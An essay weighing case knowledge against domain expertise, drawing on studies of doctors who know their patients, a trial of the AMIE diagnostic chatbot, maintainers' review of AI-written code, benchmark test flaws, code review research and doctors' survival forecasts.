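The actor's answer to a doctor who followed up a hint depended on the version of the scenario. In the plain version, following up either hint revealed no complication. In the others, the answers revealed a medical complication, a contextual one (such as trouble getting to appointments), or one of each. A doctor who missed a complication would choose the wrong treatment.

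| Version of the visit | Plans free of error |
|---|---|
| No complication | 73% |
| Medical complication | 38% |
| Contextual complication | 22% |
| Both | 9% |

The doctors followed up 63% of the medical hints and 51% of the contextual ones. They usually had to follow up to make a correct plan, but doing so did not guarantee one, so some doctors must have heard about the complication and still chosen the wrong treatment.

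The two kinds of complication seem to have led to errors independently. A medical complication cut the share of error-free plans to about half the rate in uncomplicated cases, and a contextual one cut it to about 30% of that rate. If the effects multiplied, about 11% of plans would be error-free when both complications were present, close to the 9% that Weiner and colleagues found.

All the doctors in this study were meeting the patients for the first time, so it shows that experts make mistakes when they lack context, but not that knowing the patient prevents them. A regular doctor might already have known about the trouble with transport, or might have stopped asking about such things years ago. The doctors also got the plan wrong in most visits where the only complication was medical, which was within their own field. The researchers designed every visit to give the doctor a chance to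 go wrong, so these error rates don't represent ordinary practice.

*Patient-Centered Decision Making and Health Care Outcomes* (Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues, 2013) followed real patients, who secretly recorded their appointments. Physician's Weekly reports that the study included 774 patients and 139 doctors in training. The researchers confirmed 208 cases in which something in the patient's life was affecting their care, and had outcomes for 157 of them. The outcome improved in 71% of the 96 cases where the doctor's plan dealt with the problem, and in 46% of the other 61. The team's 2020 study used much the same method and got almost identical figures.

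Patients whose doctors pay attention to their circumstances therefore seem to do better, although this may be partly because the problems those doctors dealt with were easier to solve. But a doctor can pay attention at a first meeting by asking a good question. To find out whether already knowing the patient helps, researchers have to compare doctors who know their patients with doctors who don't.

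### Hospital patients and their own doctors

Stevens, Nyweide and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Hospital Resource Use and Outcomes Among Hospitalists, Primary Care Physicians*, made this comparison for 560,651 hospital admissions in 2013. The patients were Medicare beneficiaries aged 66 or older with one of 20 common types of diagnosis.

Three kinds of doctor were in charge of the patients. Hospitalists work almost entirely in hospitals, so they know hospital care well but usually not the patient. A patient's own primary care doctor was the one who had handled the largest share of the patient's visits to generalists over the previous year. The rest were other generalists, such as members of a group practice covering for colleagues, who did not specialise in hospital care and probably knew little about the patient.

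| Doctor in charge | Share of admissions | Deaths within 30 days | Adjusted odds of death | Patients discharged to their home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitalist | 59.7% | 10.8% | 1 (reference) | 64.0% |
| Patient's own doctor | 14.2% | 8.6% | 0.94 | 68.5% |
| Other generalist | 26.1% | 11.0% | 1.09 | 62.1% |

The raw death rates exaggerate the advantage of having one's own doctor. Patients treated by their own doctor were less likely to have come from a nursing facility, for example, and more likely to be in a small hospital. After the researchers adjusted for differences like these, including age, chronic illnesses, the severity of the diagnosis, and the hospital's size and type, these patients' odds of death were 6% lower than those of hospitalists' patients. If 10.8% of hospitalists' patients die, that means a death rate of about 10.2%, so the gap shrinks from 2.2 percentage points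 to about 0.6.

The other generalists' patients had almost the same raw death rate as the hospitalists' patients, but after adjustment their odds of death were 9% higher, which corresponds to a death rate of about 11.7%. They were also the most likely to return to hospital within a month.

The third group, the other generalists, makes it harder to argue that doctors based outside hospitals simply get easier patients, because these generalists were also based outside hospitals and their patients did worst. Compared with the generalists' patients, hospitalists' patients had about 8% lower odds of death, and patients treated by a doctor who knew them had about 14% lower odds. This fits the reasoning behind Social Security's old rule on treating doctors. All three groups had medical training, so the study provides little evidence about how a layperson who knows the patient would do. It also had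 no group that combined a hospitalist's experience with knowledge of the patient.

The remaining worry is confounding, meaning something other than the doctor might explain the difference. Stevens and colleagues worked from insurance claims, which lack clinical detail such as whether a patient could still walk or dress without help. A family doctor might hand the sickest patients to a hospitalist, or a patient who collapses far from home might be treated by an unfamiliar doctor. Either would make patients' own doctors look better than they are.

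Most of the primary care doctors in the study also treated other doctors' patients in hospital, so the researchers compared the two groups of patients for doctors who had at least five of each. These doctors had fewer deaths, called in fewer specialists and sent more people home when the patients were their own. This makes it unlikely that the results were better simply because doctors who follow their patients into hospital are better doctors. Their own patients may still have been less ill in ways that the claims data don't show.

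Even if the effect is real, better decisions may not have caused it. After adjustment, patients stayed in hospital 12% longer under their own doctor than under a hospitalist, and the extra days might have helped some of them.

### Years with the same doctor

Researchers have also studied patients outside hospital who keep seeing the same general practitioner. Engström, André and colleagues (2025), in *Personal GP continuity improves healthcare outcomes in primary care populations*, reviewed 18 such studies. Four of them, with 5.6 million patients in total, measured deaths. The reviewers concluded with moderate confidence that more continuity probably reduces premature deaths by 10–15%. In one of the four, people who had kept the same doctor for more than 15 years had 25% lower odds of dying than people in their first year with a doctor.

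All 18 studies were observational, and serious illness can itself disrupt continuity, because the patient may see emergency doctors and locums, or move to a nursing home and change doctors. Eight of the studies measured continuity before the period in which they counted outcomes. This helps, but a patient may still die in the later period from an illness that disrupted their care in the earlier one.

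*Continuity and breaches in GP care and their associations with mortality* measured continuity in Norway from 2013 to 2016 and deaths over the next two years. It compared people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung disease, by the share of their visits for it that were with their regular doctor. Those who saw their regular doctor at less than a quarter of these visits had a 47% higher risk of death than those who did at three quarters or more. Perhaps their regular doctors would have looked after them better. But people whose lungs are failing probably also need urgent care more often, from whoever is on duty.

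Some studies have linked high continuity of care to higher death rates. *The Association of Longitudinal and Interpersonal Continuity of Care* followed 1,219 Medicare patients for five years, during which 22% died. After adjustment, patients who concentrated their visits most on one doctor died at more than twice the rate of those who did so least. But patients who reported the longest relationships with their doctor died at about half the rate of those who reported the shortest. *Continuity of care and mortality in patients with type 2 diabetes* (Mellanen, Kauppila and colleagues, 2025), a Finnish study, found that continuity had only a minor effect on deaths, and that deaths rose again when continuity was high.

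The length of the relationship is arguably the better guide to how well a doctor knows a patient, so the American result counts less against people who know the case than it first seems to. But if the effect reverses when researchers measure continuity differently, its exact size deserves little weight.

Random assignment would remove most of these doubts, and at least one trial has used it. Researchers randomly assigned 776 men aged 55 and over to see either the same practitioner at each outpatient visit or different ones. Over 18 months, 20% of the men who saw the same practitioner had an emergency hospital admission, compared with 39% of the others. Their hospital stays averaged 15.5 days, compared with 25.5. This is good evidence that seeing the same practitioner helps older men stay out of hospital. It does not show that the practitioners made more accurate judgments, because the men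 who saw the same one also thought better of their practitioners and may have followed their advice more closely.

### Time to a cancer diagnosis

Ridd, Santos Ferreira and colleagues (2015), in *Patient–doctor continuity and diagnosis of cancer*, came closer to measuring judgment. They used English records for 2,955 people with breast cancer, 7,394 with bowel cancer and 8,143 with lung cancer. For each person, they found the first visit at which a general practitioner recorded a relevant symptom. They measured how many of the patient's visits over the two years before diagnosis were to that doctor, and how long the diagnosis took.

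Overall, continuity made almost no difference. For bowel cancer, a 10% increase in continuity went with a 1% longer wait for a diagnosis, which adds up to about a week at most. Continuity had no clear effect for the other two cancers.

The researchers also separated visits before the first symptom from those after it. Patients with bowel or lung cancer who had seen the same doctor before the first symptom waited slightly longer for a diagnosis. Those who kept seeing that doctor afterwards waited slightly less, by up to 14 days for bowel cancer (median wait 80 days) and 18 days for lung cancer (median wait 104 days). A doctor who knows that a patient is often tired may think nothing of it when the patient mentions tiredness again, but follow-up visits with the same doctor make it easier to notice that the tiredness has got worse.

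The second effect could partly be reverse causation. A patient who is diagnosed quickly has less time to see other doctors, which makes continuity look high, although the researchers adjusted for the number of visits. Neither effect appeared for breast cancer. Most of those patients had a lump or another high-risk sign, and doctors referred 87% of them the same day, so knowing the patient could add little.

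The study included only people who turned out to have cancer. A doctor who sent every tired patient for a scan would do very well on this measure, and the patients scanned needlessly would not appear in the data.

### What changes when a specialist takes over

People who favour domain experts can point out that specialists often reach a different diagnosis from the doctor who knows the patient. *Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (2017) compared diagnoses for 286 patients whom primary care clinicians referred to Mayo Clinic, a large US medical centre, in 2009 and 2010. Mayo's final diagnosis was the same as the referring clinician's in 12% of cases, a more precise version of it in 66%, and distinctly different in 21%.

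Mayo Clinic presented this as research into the extent of diagnostic error, which assumes that the later diagnosis was right. But the final diagnosis was Mayo's own, so its doctors were counted as right whenever the two diagnoses differed. They could also run further tests and build on what the first clinician had already ruled out. Clinicians also tend to refer the patients who puzzle them. If a family doctor sends a patient to Mayo because the symptoms don't fit the obvious diagnosis, and Mayo finds a different one, the family doctor was right to doubt the obvious diagnosis.

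Patients who ask for a second opinion themselves probably have less puzzling cases, and their diagnoses change less often. The review *Patient-initiated second medical consultations* reports that second doctors confirmed the diagnosis in 50–57% of cases and changed it in 13–15%, which is still a lot.

But specialists also disagree with each other. In *Second opinion for degenerative spinal conditions*, 485 patients who had already seen a surgeon got a joint second opinion from an orthopaedic surgeon and a rehabilitation doctor. The two diagnoses matched for 53% of patients. When the first surgeon had diagnosed a trapped nerve in the neck, the second-opinion doctors agreed in 36 of 99 cases. So some of the changes at Mayo may reflect ordinary disagreement between doctors rather than a lack of expertise in primary care.

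The value of expertise is easier to see when both doctors have the same information. In *Clinical value of second opinions in oncology*, 13 of 120 cancer patients had a change of diagnosis important enough to alter their treatment. Five of those changes came from rereading scans made elsewhere. Rereading a scan depends mostly on skill, so an outside expert can do it well without knowing how the patient lives.

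Other studies compare patients' outcomes rather than diagnoses. Smetana, Landon and Bindman (2007) reviewed 49 studies of specialist and generalist care for people with a single condition. Specialists did better in 24 studies and generalists in four. Thirteen found no difference, and the rest had mixed results. However, the studies that favoured specialists were less likely to account for factors such as the doctor's experience and the support available at the practice. The reviewers thought the whole literature had important weaknesses.

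Specialists should also do best when the patient has a single condition. Someone with heart failure, diabetes and depression needs a plan that covers all three, and a cardiologist may know little about two of them. *Specialty Care Use in US Patients with Chronic Diseases* cites an earlier review in which specialists handled conditions such as heart attacks and HIV better but were more likely to order unnecessary tests.

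Matching patients with specialists in their condition does not always help either. *Relevant vs non-relevant subspecialist for patients hospitalised in internal medicine* compared patients at a local hospital who were treated by a specialist in their condition with patients treated by a specialist in something else. After adjustment, the two groups did not differ significantly in deaths, readmissions or length of stay. The researchers had no data on how severe each illness was, so they may have missed a real effect.

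The generalists in these studies were not necessarily the patients' own doctors. Comparing a cardiologist with a generalist who has never met the patient shows the value of knowing more cardiology, but not whether it outweighs the value of knowing the patient. Stevens and colleagues' study comes closer to answering that question, though hospitalists are not specialists in the patient's disease.

### AMIE's plans and the doctors' plans

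*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) compared AMIE, a medical chatbot that Google built on its Gemini 2.5 models, with doctors on the same real patients. The 100 patients chatted with AMIE by text in 2025, up to five days before urgent but non-emergency appointments at a Boston clinic. AMIE asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses. It also wrote a plan for tests, treatment and follow-up, which the researchers kept from both patients and doctors.

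Of the 100 patients, 98 went on to see a doctor. Eight weeks later, three internists determined each patient's final diagnosis from their record. AMIE's list had included that diagnosis in 90% of cases and ranked it first in 56%. Other internists then rated AMIE's diagnoses and plans alongside the doctors', without knowing which were AMIE's. The table shows how many of the 98 cases got the top rating.

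| Quality rated | Doctors | AMIE | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of diagnoses | 66 | 59 | No |
| Appropriateness of the plan | 74 | 64 | No |
| Safety of the plan | 87 | 86 | No |
| Practicality of the plan | 91 | 73 | Yes |
| Cost-effectiveness of the plan | 86 | 66 | Yes |

Overall, the raters preferred the doctor's plan in 26 cases and AMIE's in 25, and called the rest equal. So AMIE's plans were about as good medically but harder to carry out and more wasteful, roughly as one would expect from a capable expert who doesn't know the case.

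The doctors had more information than AMIE, which had only its chat with the patient. They could examine the patient and read the medical record, and most of those who answered a survey had also read the chat. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that AMIE considered a wider range of diagnoses because it had less information, and so recommended more tests than necessary. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026), in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, add that the doctors knew how the clinic worked. Neither explanation requires the doctor to have known the patient for years, and the doctor was not always the patient's regular one. Newer models with access to the record might close much of the gap.

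The raters' knowledge matters as much as the doctors'. Eight internists did the rating, with three on each case. They had not taken part in the consultations, but they read the patients' chats with AMIE, and most worked at the hospital that runs the clinic. To rate practicality, they judged whether a plan would be easy to carry out "given the context of our health system". They were outside experts who knew the clinic well but the patient only slightly, so they could recognise a test that the clinic would struggle to arrange but not a treatment that the patient could not afford.

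The study may underestimate the value of the doctors' knowledge of their patients. To hide who had written each plan, the researchers used a language model to rewrite all of them as six short recommendations. A doctor who chose an unusual drug because of something the patient said would have had little room to explain why, and the raters might have marked the plan down.

However, the disguise was imperfect. The raters guessed who had written what in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, or about 70% of their guesses. If they recognised their colleagues' plans, they may have rated them more generously.

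The patients in the study also answered some of the same questions about the chats as the internists. They rated AMIE lower than the internists did on understanding and addressing patients' concerns, showing empathy and looking after patients' welfare.

### Outcomes and accurate judgments

Outcomes are an unreliable check on judgment. In Weiner and colleagues' 2013 study, 71% of plans that dealt with the patient's circumstances ended well, compared with 46% of plans that did not. If half of all plans deal with the patient's circumstances, learning only that a plan ended well should raise confidence that it did so from 50% to 61%, and learning only that it ended badly should lower that confidence to 35%.

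Comparing two judges this way takes a lot of patients. Suppose one doctor's plans address the patient's circumstances 80% of the time and another's 60%, a large difference in skill. With the same success rates, 66% of the first doctor's patients would do well and 61% of the second's. Even if the patients were otherwise alike, a researcher would need about 1,450 per doctor to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

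Larger studies can rule out chance, but they don't separate the effect of the doctor's knowledge of the patient from the other effects of a familiar doctor. Engström and colleagues note that patients who keep seeing the same doctor trust that doctor more and are more likely to take their drugs, and that the doctor feels more responsible for them. These effects could save lives even if the doctor's decisions were no more accurate. If a health service had family doctors approve AI recommendations without seeing the patient, it would benefit from what they know but perhaps get little of these other benefits.

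Some measures test judgment more directly. A doctor's estimate of how long a patient will live can be compared with how long the patient actually lives. Weiner and colleagues used actors as patients, so they knew in advance which plans would be wrong, but only for complications they had written into the script.

Similar methods could test who is better at checking AI outputs. Researchers could give the same AI-written plans, some with domain errors and some with contextual ones, to each patient's own doctor and to an outside specialist, and count the errors each caught. Brodeur and colleagues had most of what such a test needs, including real patients, AI-written plans and doctors who had met the patients. But those doctors never saw AMIE's plans, so nobody who had met a patient judged whether the plan would have suited that patient.

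## What maintainers of a codebase see that others miss

In software, people who know the case already judge AI outputs every day. A programmer, or an AI agent working for one, proposes a change to a project's code, called a pull request on GitHub. Reviewers comment on the changed lines, and the author revises the change, sometimes several times. Then someone with authority over the project either merges the change into the shared code or rejects it. In open-source projects, which let anyone read the code and propose changes, this person is a maintainer. According to *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026), maintainers consider not only whether a change works but also whether it fits the project's conventions, design and architecture. They are context holders, like the code owners whose approval Google requires, and they nearly always have domain expertise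 too.

### METR's four maintainers

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested in March 2026 whether maintainers would merge AI-written code that passes automated tests. The code was written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. For each problem, a model gets a description and the project's code from before the problem was fixed, and hidden tests check its solution.

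The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* names the researchers as Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush. They recruited four maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, covering 95 of the 500 problems, and accepted each change or asked for more work. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a change. They may sometimes have guessed, since AI-written code can have a recognisable style and the human solutions were already part of their projects.

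Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average about 24 percentage points below the models' pass rate on the tests, compared with 35 points without it. Together, these gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of problems but satisfied the maintainers on about 23%, or a third after the adjustment. By the adjusted figures, maintainers would reject a little over 40% of the changes that pass, which METR rounds to half.

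The adjustment is uncertain because it rests on only 47 human-written changes. The true acceptance rate for human-written changes could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between 16 and 30 points. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Pytest may have unusually high standards, or the one maintainer who reviewed its changes may just be strict.

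The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes passed the tests but did not solve the problem or had bugs of their own. Others broke code elsewhere in the project. The rest worked but were poorly written, for example too long or inconsistent with the project's standards.

A change that doesn't solve the problem usually contains a domain error, which a good programmer who had never seen pytest could probably find with enough time. Changes that break other code are harder to classify. Any programmer would agree that this is a fault, but a maintainer is more likely to know which other parts of the project depend on the changed lines. Code that ignores a local convention is a contextual error, since the same lines might be fine in another project, while needlessly long code would be bad anywhere. METR put both under code quality, so its results don't show how much of the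 gap is contextual.

The mix of faults changed as models improved. Claude 4 Opus satisfied the maintainers barely more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were only about code quality. This fits the idea that contextual errors make up a larger share of the errors better models make, though some of the quality problems were probably domain errors.

The study compares maintainers with automated tests, but no skilled programmers from outside the projects reviewed the same changes. This is its main limitation for choosing a judge, because an outside expert might have caught most of what the maintainers caught. The models had only one attempt, while a human contributor would normally get comments and try again, so METR does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do. The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks, and METR asked them to ignore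 missing tests, which helped the models.

The newest model in the study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, is also more than a year old. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, De Icaza (2026) estimates that about 80% of the changes people now propose to his seven-year-old software library involve AI. He writes that early AI fixes treated symptoms and showed no understanding of the system, but that in the past year they have gone from flat-out wrong to roughly right. This is one maintainer's impression, but it suggests that the gap METR found would be smaller today.

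### Tests that reject good solutions

METR found that maintainers would reject some code that passes a benchmark's tests. OpenAI found that good code also fails tests in the same benchmark, often because the tests depend on details missing from the problem description.

The tests come from the change the project originally merged, so they can depend on decisions its author made. One problem was to add support for type hints (notes in the code about what kind of data it expects) to a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. The original author had written a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests load it by that name. The description doesn't mention the name, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another problem, the original change fixed three bugs in a mathematical function. The description covers only one, but the tests check all three.

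OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 of the benchmark's problems that the model o3 had not solved reliably in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need, and in 18.8%, they checked for features that the description didn't mention. OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, so the share of flawed problems in the whole benchmark is probably lower, but the ones found in this review alone make up 16% of it.

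A model could still pass some of these tests by drawing on training data about the project. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, needed a setting, `edit_only`, that the description did not ask for. The model's reasoning included roughly which version of Django had introduced the setting. So the benchmark partly rewarded knowledge of the case, which came from training data about later versions of the project.

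OpenAI's findings also affect METR's result. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. It had checked this on 27 problems and found only one where the tests rejected a good solution. If such cases are more common, the maintainers would have accepted more of the models' work, and the true gap is smaller.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 problems are broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher identified 200 broken problems, while human engineers, with five reviewing each problem, identified 249. OpenAI partly blames the way open-source projects work. Maintainers and contributors often decide what a change should do in long discussions, and the original description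 may not reflect what they agreed.

The AI agents could search each project's code. OpenAI says this helped them distinguish requirements that nobody could have guessed from those that nearby code makes clear. A test may therefore seem unfair to someone who has read only the description but reasonable to someone who knows the project.

### Microsoft reviewers who knew the file

Research on human-written code comes closer to comparing reviewers who know the code with reviewers who don't. In *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews* (2015), Bosu, Greiler and Bird analysed about 1.5 million review comments from five Microsoft projects. They first asked seven developers to rate comments on their own changes, reasoning that the author of a change can best judge whether a comment helped. They then labelled 844 more comments themselves and used both sets of labels to train a classifier. The classifier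 relies mainly on whether the author later changed the code next to the comment, and it classed 65.5% of the comments as useful.

When reviewers had reviewed a file before, 65–71% of their comments were useful, depending on the project, compared with 32–37% when they were reviewing it for the first time. The share of useful comments rose until about the fifth review, then levelled off at 70–80%.

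The researchers also looked at whether reviewers had ever changed the file and how long they had worked at Microsoft. The table shows the share of useful comments.

| Project | Never changed the file | Had changed the file | New to Microsoft | After the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 66% | 74% | 60% | 66% |
| Bing | 60% | 71% | 62% | 67% |
| Visual Studio | 66% | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| Office | 67% | 72% | 60% | 68% |
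| Exchange | 62% | 63% | 60–65% | 60–65% |

Having reviewed a file before helped reviewers much more than having changed it. The researchers suggest that new developers often review code before they are allowed to change it, so people who had not changed a file may still have known it. Reviewers from the author's own team did no better than reviewers from other teams, so knowing the code seems to matter more than knowing the person who wrote the change.

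Bosu and colleagues did not measure general programming skill. Their closest substitute is time at Microsoft, but someone who has been there for a year has also learned the project's design and the company's tools. They examined each factor separately, so some of the first-time reviewers' disadvantage may come from being new to the job. Teams may also stop sending a file to people whose first comments on it were unhelpful, which would make repeat reviewers look better even if nobody had learned anything.

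Bosu and colleagues classed questions that reviewers asked to understand the code as not useful, because such questions do not improve the code. First-time reviewers probably ask more of them, so part of the gap may reflect curiosity rather than a failure to spot faults.

In *What Makes a Code Review Useful to OpenDev Developers?*, Turzo and Bosu (2023) got a different result for Nova, a large open-source project. They labelled 2,500 comments by hand and scored the useful ones by how highly developers rated that type of comment, so finding a bug counted for more than suggesting a better name. After they allowed for other factors, reviewers who had written or reviewed more of the file did not make significantly more useful comments, but those who had contributed more code to the whole project did, and they also raised fewer false alarms.

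This study had far fewer comments than the Microsoft study, and its statistical model explained very little of the variation in usefulness, so it could have missed a modest effect of knowing the file. An experienced maintainer may also know the project well enough to judge a file they have never opened. Contributing a lot of code is partly a sign of skill, so this study does not separate domain expertise from case context either.

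### Who writes and reviews faulty code

A comment can be useful to an author without preventing a software fault. Research on code ownership looks at faults directly. *Don't Touch My Code!*, by Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, found that failures in Windows Vista and Windows 7 were related to how many low-expertise developers had worked on the code and what share of the work its main owner had done. In open-source projects, the link between ownership and faults is weaker, and module size seems to matter much more.

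Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues (2016) studied code reviewers as well as authors in *Revisiting Code Ownership and its Relationship with Software Quality*. They found that modules were more likely to have defects after release when a larger share of their reviewers lacked expertise. McIntosh and Hassan also found a significant link between reviewers' expertise and defects in three open-source projects.

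In this research, "expertise" mostly means experience with the code in question, which is closer to case context than to domain expertise. The findings therefore favour people who know the case, but the evidence is correlational. A neglected module, for example, might have both inexperienced reviewers and many defects because nobody wants to work on it.

*Ownership, Experience and Defects* (2011) found that a programmer's experience with a particular file mattered more than their general experience. This is the clearest sign that knowing the code adds something beyond general experience, but the study was about people writing code, and a good reviewer needs somewhat different skills.

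It is harder to find out how many defects reviewers miss. Researchers at Microsoft reported that only about 15% of review comments point to a possible defect, but as the Entropic Thoughts blog post *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* argues, this figure doesn't measure the share of defects that reviewers catch. Reviewers whose 100 comments identify 15 defects have caught every defect if the code had 15, but only a tenth of them if it had 150.

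Bird and Bacchelli, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, found that Microsoft developers mainly wanted reviews to find defects, but that reviews were less about defects than they expected. According to Turzo and Bosu, an earlier study at Mozilla found that reviewers with more experience of the project missed fewer defects, and that changes to many files were more likely to have defects that reviewers missed. This is some evidence that maintainers see defects others miss, but their experience combines skill with knowledge of the project.

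### How projects treat changes by AI agents

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) classified the reasons for 600 rejections of agent-written changes. Faults in the code accounted for 22%. Problems with the proposal itself, such as duplicating someone else's work or adding a feature the project did not want, accounted for another 31%. Reading the code would not reveal either problem, so a skilled outsider might well have approved those changes. In 38% of cases, however, reviewers had abandoned the change, which is weak evidence about its quality.

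*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) compared agent-written changes with human-written ones and inspected 92 rejected changes by hand. According to Farrag's summary in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), most rejections with a stated reason reflected the project's context. But counting merges can credit the agent with work a reviewer did. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 717 agent-written changes and found that 15.4% of the merged ones had needed explicit involvement from a reviewer.

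Farrag tried to measure how often reviewers use knowledge that is not in the change itself. In one project, an agent updated some documentation, and a reviewer pointed out that people more commonly use a different function, defined in a file the agent had not touched. Farrag searched 92,042 comments on agent-written changes for names of existing code outside the change and found them in 6.5%. The share of comments that draw on such knowledge is probably higher, because the method misses many references and a reviewer can explain a convention without naming any code.

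These references were more common in larger projects. A tenfold increase in the number of code files raised the odds of one by 35%, which would take a share of 6%, for example, to about 8%. Human-written changes showed a similar pattern. So agents are not clearly worse than people at finding the relevant parts of a large project, or at least reviewers don't correct them much more often. But many agent-written changes come from developers who know the project and may fix such problems before anyone else sees them.

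*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) compared human and AI reviewers across 278,790 code review conversations in 300 open-source projects. More than 95% of the AI reviewers' comments were about improving code or finding defects, while human reviewers also discussed testing, asked about the code and passed on knowledge. Projects adopted 16.6% of the AI reviewers' suggestions, a significantly lower rate than for human suggestions. The AI suggestions they adopted increased the code's length and complexity more than the adopted human suggestions did.

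The projects' own developers decided which suggestions to adopt, so this favours maintainers less than it appears to. They may have rejected some good AI suggestions because they trusted a colleague more than a machine. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) has a similar limitation as a test of accuracy, because it scores AI reviewers against the problems that human reviewers raised. An AI reviewer that found a serious fault the human reviewers missed would not necessarily score well.

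*Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) relies on whether AI agents repaired violations of known rules, rather than on reviewers' opinions. The researchers gave two Claude models, Haiku and Sonnet, feedback on 30 pull requests, 25 of which had defects. The models did not do significantly better with feedback from GitHub Copilot's automatic review than they did alone. They did with feedback from another tool, and the largest gains were on project-specific rules. Copilot could see the maintainers' instruction files, but by default it checks code against general good practice.

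On the five pull requests without defects, both models made unnecessary edits in 12 of 15 runs after reading Copilot's comments. General advice can therefore do harm when a project has good reasons for its code. But the experiment does not show that an AI reviewer needs years of experience with a project, because the researchers did not test Copilot with the project's rules written into its review instructions.

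Maintainers' knowledge of a codebase helps only if they look at the change. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written changes in popular projects and found no recorded review for 61% of them. AI agents were the only reviewers for another 23%, which leaves about 16% with a recorded review by a person. Some maintainers probably read changes without commenting, so the share seen by a person is higher. But unless they do so very often, projects are accepting or rejecting many AI-written changes without using maintainers' knowledge of the codebase.

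## Whether closeness to the case biases the judge

Critics argue that attachment, hope, habit and self-interest distort the judgment of people who know the case, so a stranger may see it more clearly. The family doctor who rejects the higher dose may like the patient and want the treatment to have worked. The patient's daughter may hope so much for good news that she plays down a bad week. A maintainer may reject good code out of habit, and someone who asks a chatbot about their own business plan has money at stake.

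### Doctors who predicted their patients' survival

Survival forecasts are a good test of whether closeness to the case biases the judge, because the answer comes soon and is hard to dispute. *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients* (Christakis and Lamont, 2000) compared 343 doctors' predictions for 468 patients with the dates of death. The researchers telephoned the doctors just after they had referred the patients to five hospice programmes in Chicago and asked how long each patient would live. The doctors gave these estimates only to the researchers, so a wish to spare patients' feelings cannot explain the errors.

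Christakis and Lamont counted a prediction as accurate if the patient's actual survival was no more than a third longer or shorter than predicted. By that measure, 20% of predictions were accurate, 63% were too optimistic and 17% were too pessimistic. According to *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care*, the median prediction in this study was 77 days, about three times the median survival of 24 days.

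Doctors who had known their patients longer made less accurate predictions. After adjustment for the patient's illness and the doctor's background, each extra year of knowing the patient raised the odds of a too pessimistic prediction, compared with an accurate one, by 12%, so five extra years would raise them by about 76%. Among all predictions in the sample that were not too optimistic, 47% were too pessimistic, and a 76% rise in the odds would take that share to about 61%.

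Christakis and Lamont suggest that doctors who have less contact with a patient may predict better because they are less personally invested in the outcome. In a commentary printed with the study, the physician Julia Smith agrees that doctors become attached to patients they have known a long time. She recalls a woman with advanced breast cancer who came into hospital with bleeding. Smith was optimistic and did not want to scare her, so she did not ask whether the woman would want resuscitation. That night the woman went into shock and ended up on a ventilator in intensive care, which distressed her husband.

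Attachment plausibly explains the general optimism, but it doesn't fit the 12% figure, which is for predictions that were too short. A doctor who cannot face losing a patient should overestimate how long the patient will live. Christakis and Lamont write that longer relationships made errors in general more likely, but they give no figure for optimistic errors. Pessimistic errors were also more likely when the doctor had examined the patient recently. Perhaps those doctors had seen the patient during a crisis and gave it too much weight.

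Specialists did not clearly do better. The table groups the predictions by the doctor's field.

| Doctor's field | Predictions | Too optimistic | Accurate | Too pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncology | 105 | 68% | 23% | 9% |
| Other medical specialties | 79 | 63% | 10% | 27% |
| General internal medicine or geriatrics | 180 | 66% | 17% | 17% |
| Family or general practice | 67 | 54% | 27% | 19% |
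| Surgery or other | 30 | 50% | 37% | 13% |

Most of the patients had cancer, yet oncologists were accurate no more often than family doctors. After adjustment, the odds of a prediction being too pessimistic rather than accurate were about 3.3 times as high for the other medical specialists as for general internists and geriatricians. That estimate is very uncertain, and the true difference could be anywhere from almost none to tenfold.

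Long experience seemed to help. The most experienced quarter of doctors had 63% lower odds of an optimistic error and 78% lower odds of a pessimistic one. But a later review, *Timely community palliative and end-of-life care*, reports no consistent evidence that a clinician's experience or profession affects the accuracy of such predictions.

The doctors were too hopeful, but most of the problem was that they could not tell which patients would die first. The correlation between predicted and actual survival was 0.28, so the predictions accounted for only about 8% of the variation in how long patients lived. Dividing every prediction by three would have corrected the optimism without improving that correlation. A less attached doctor might not have known which patients would die first either.

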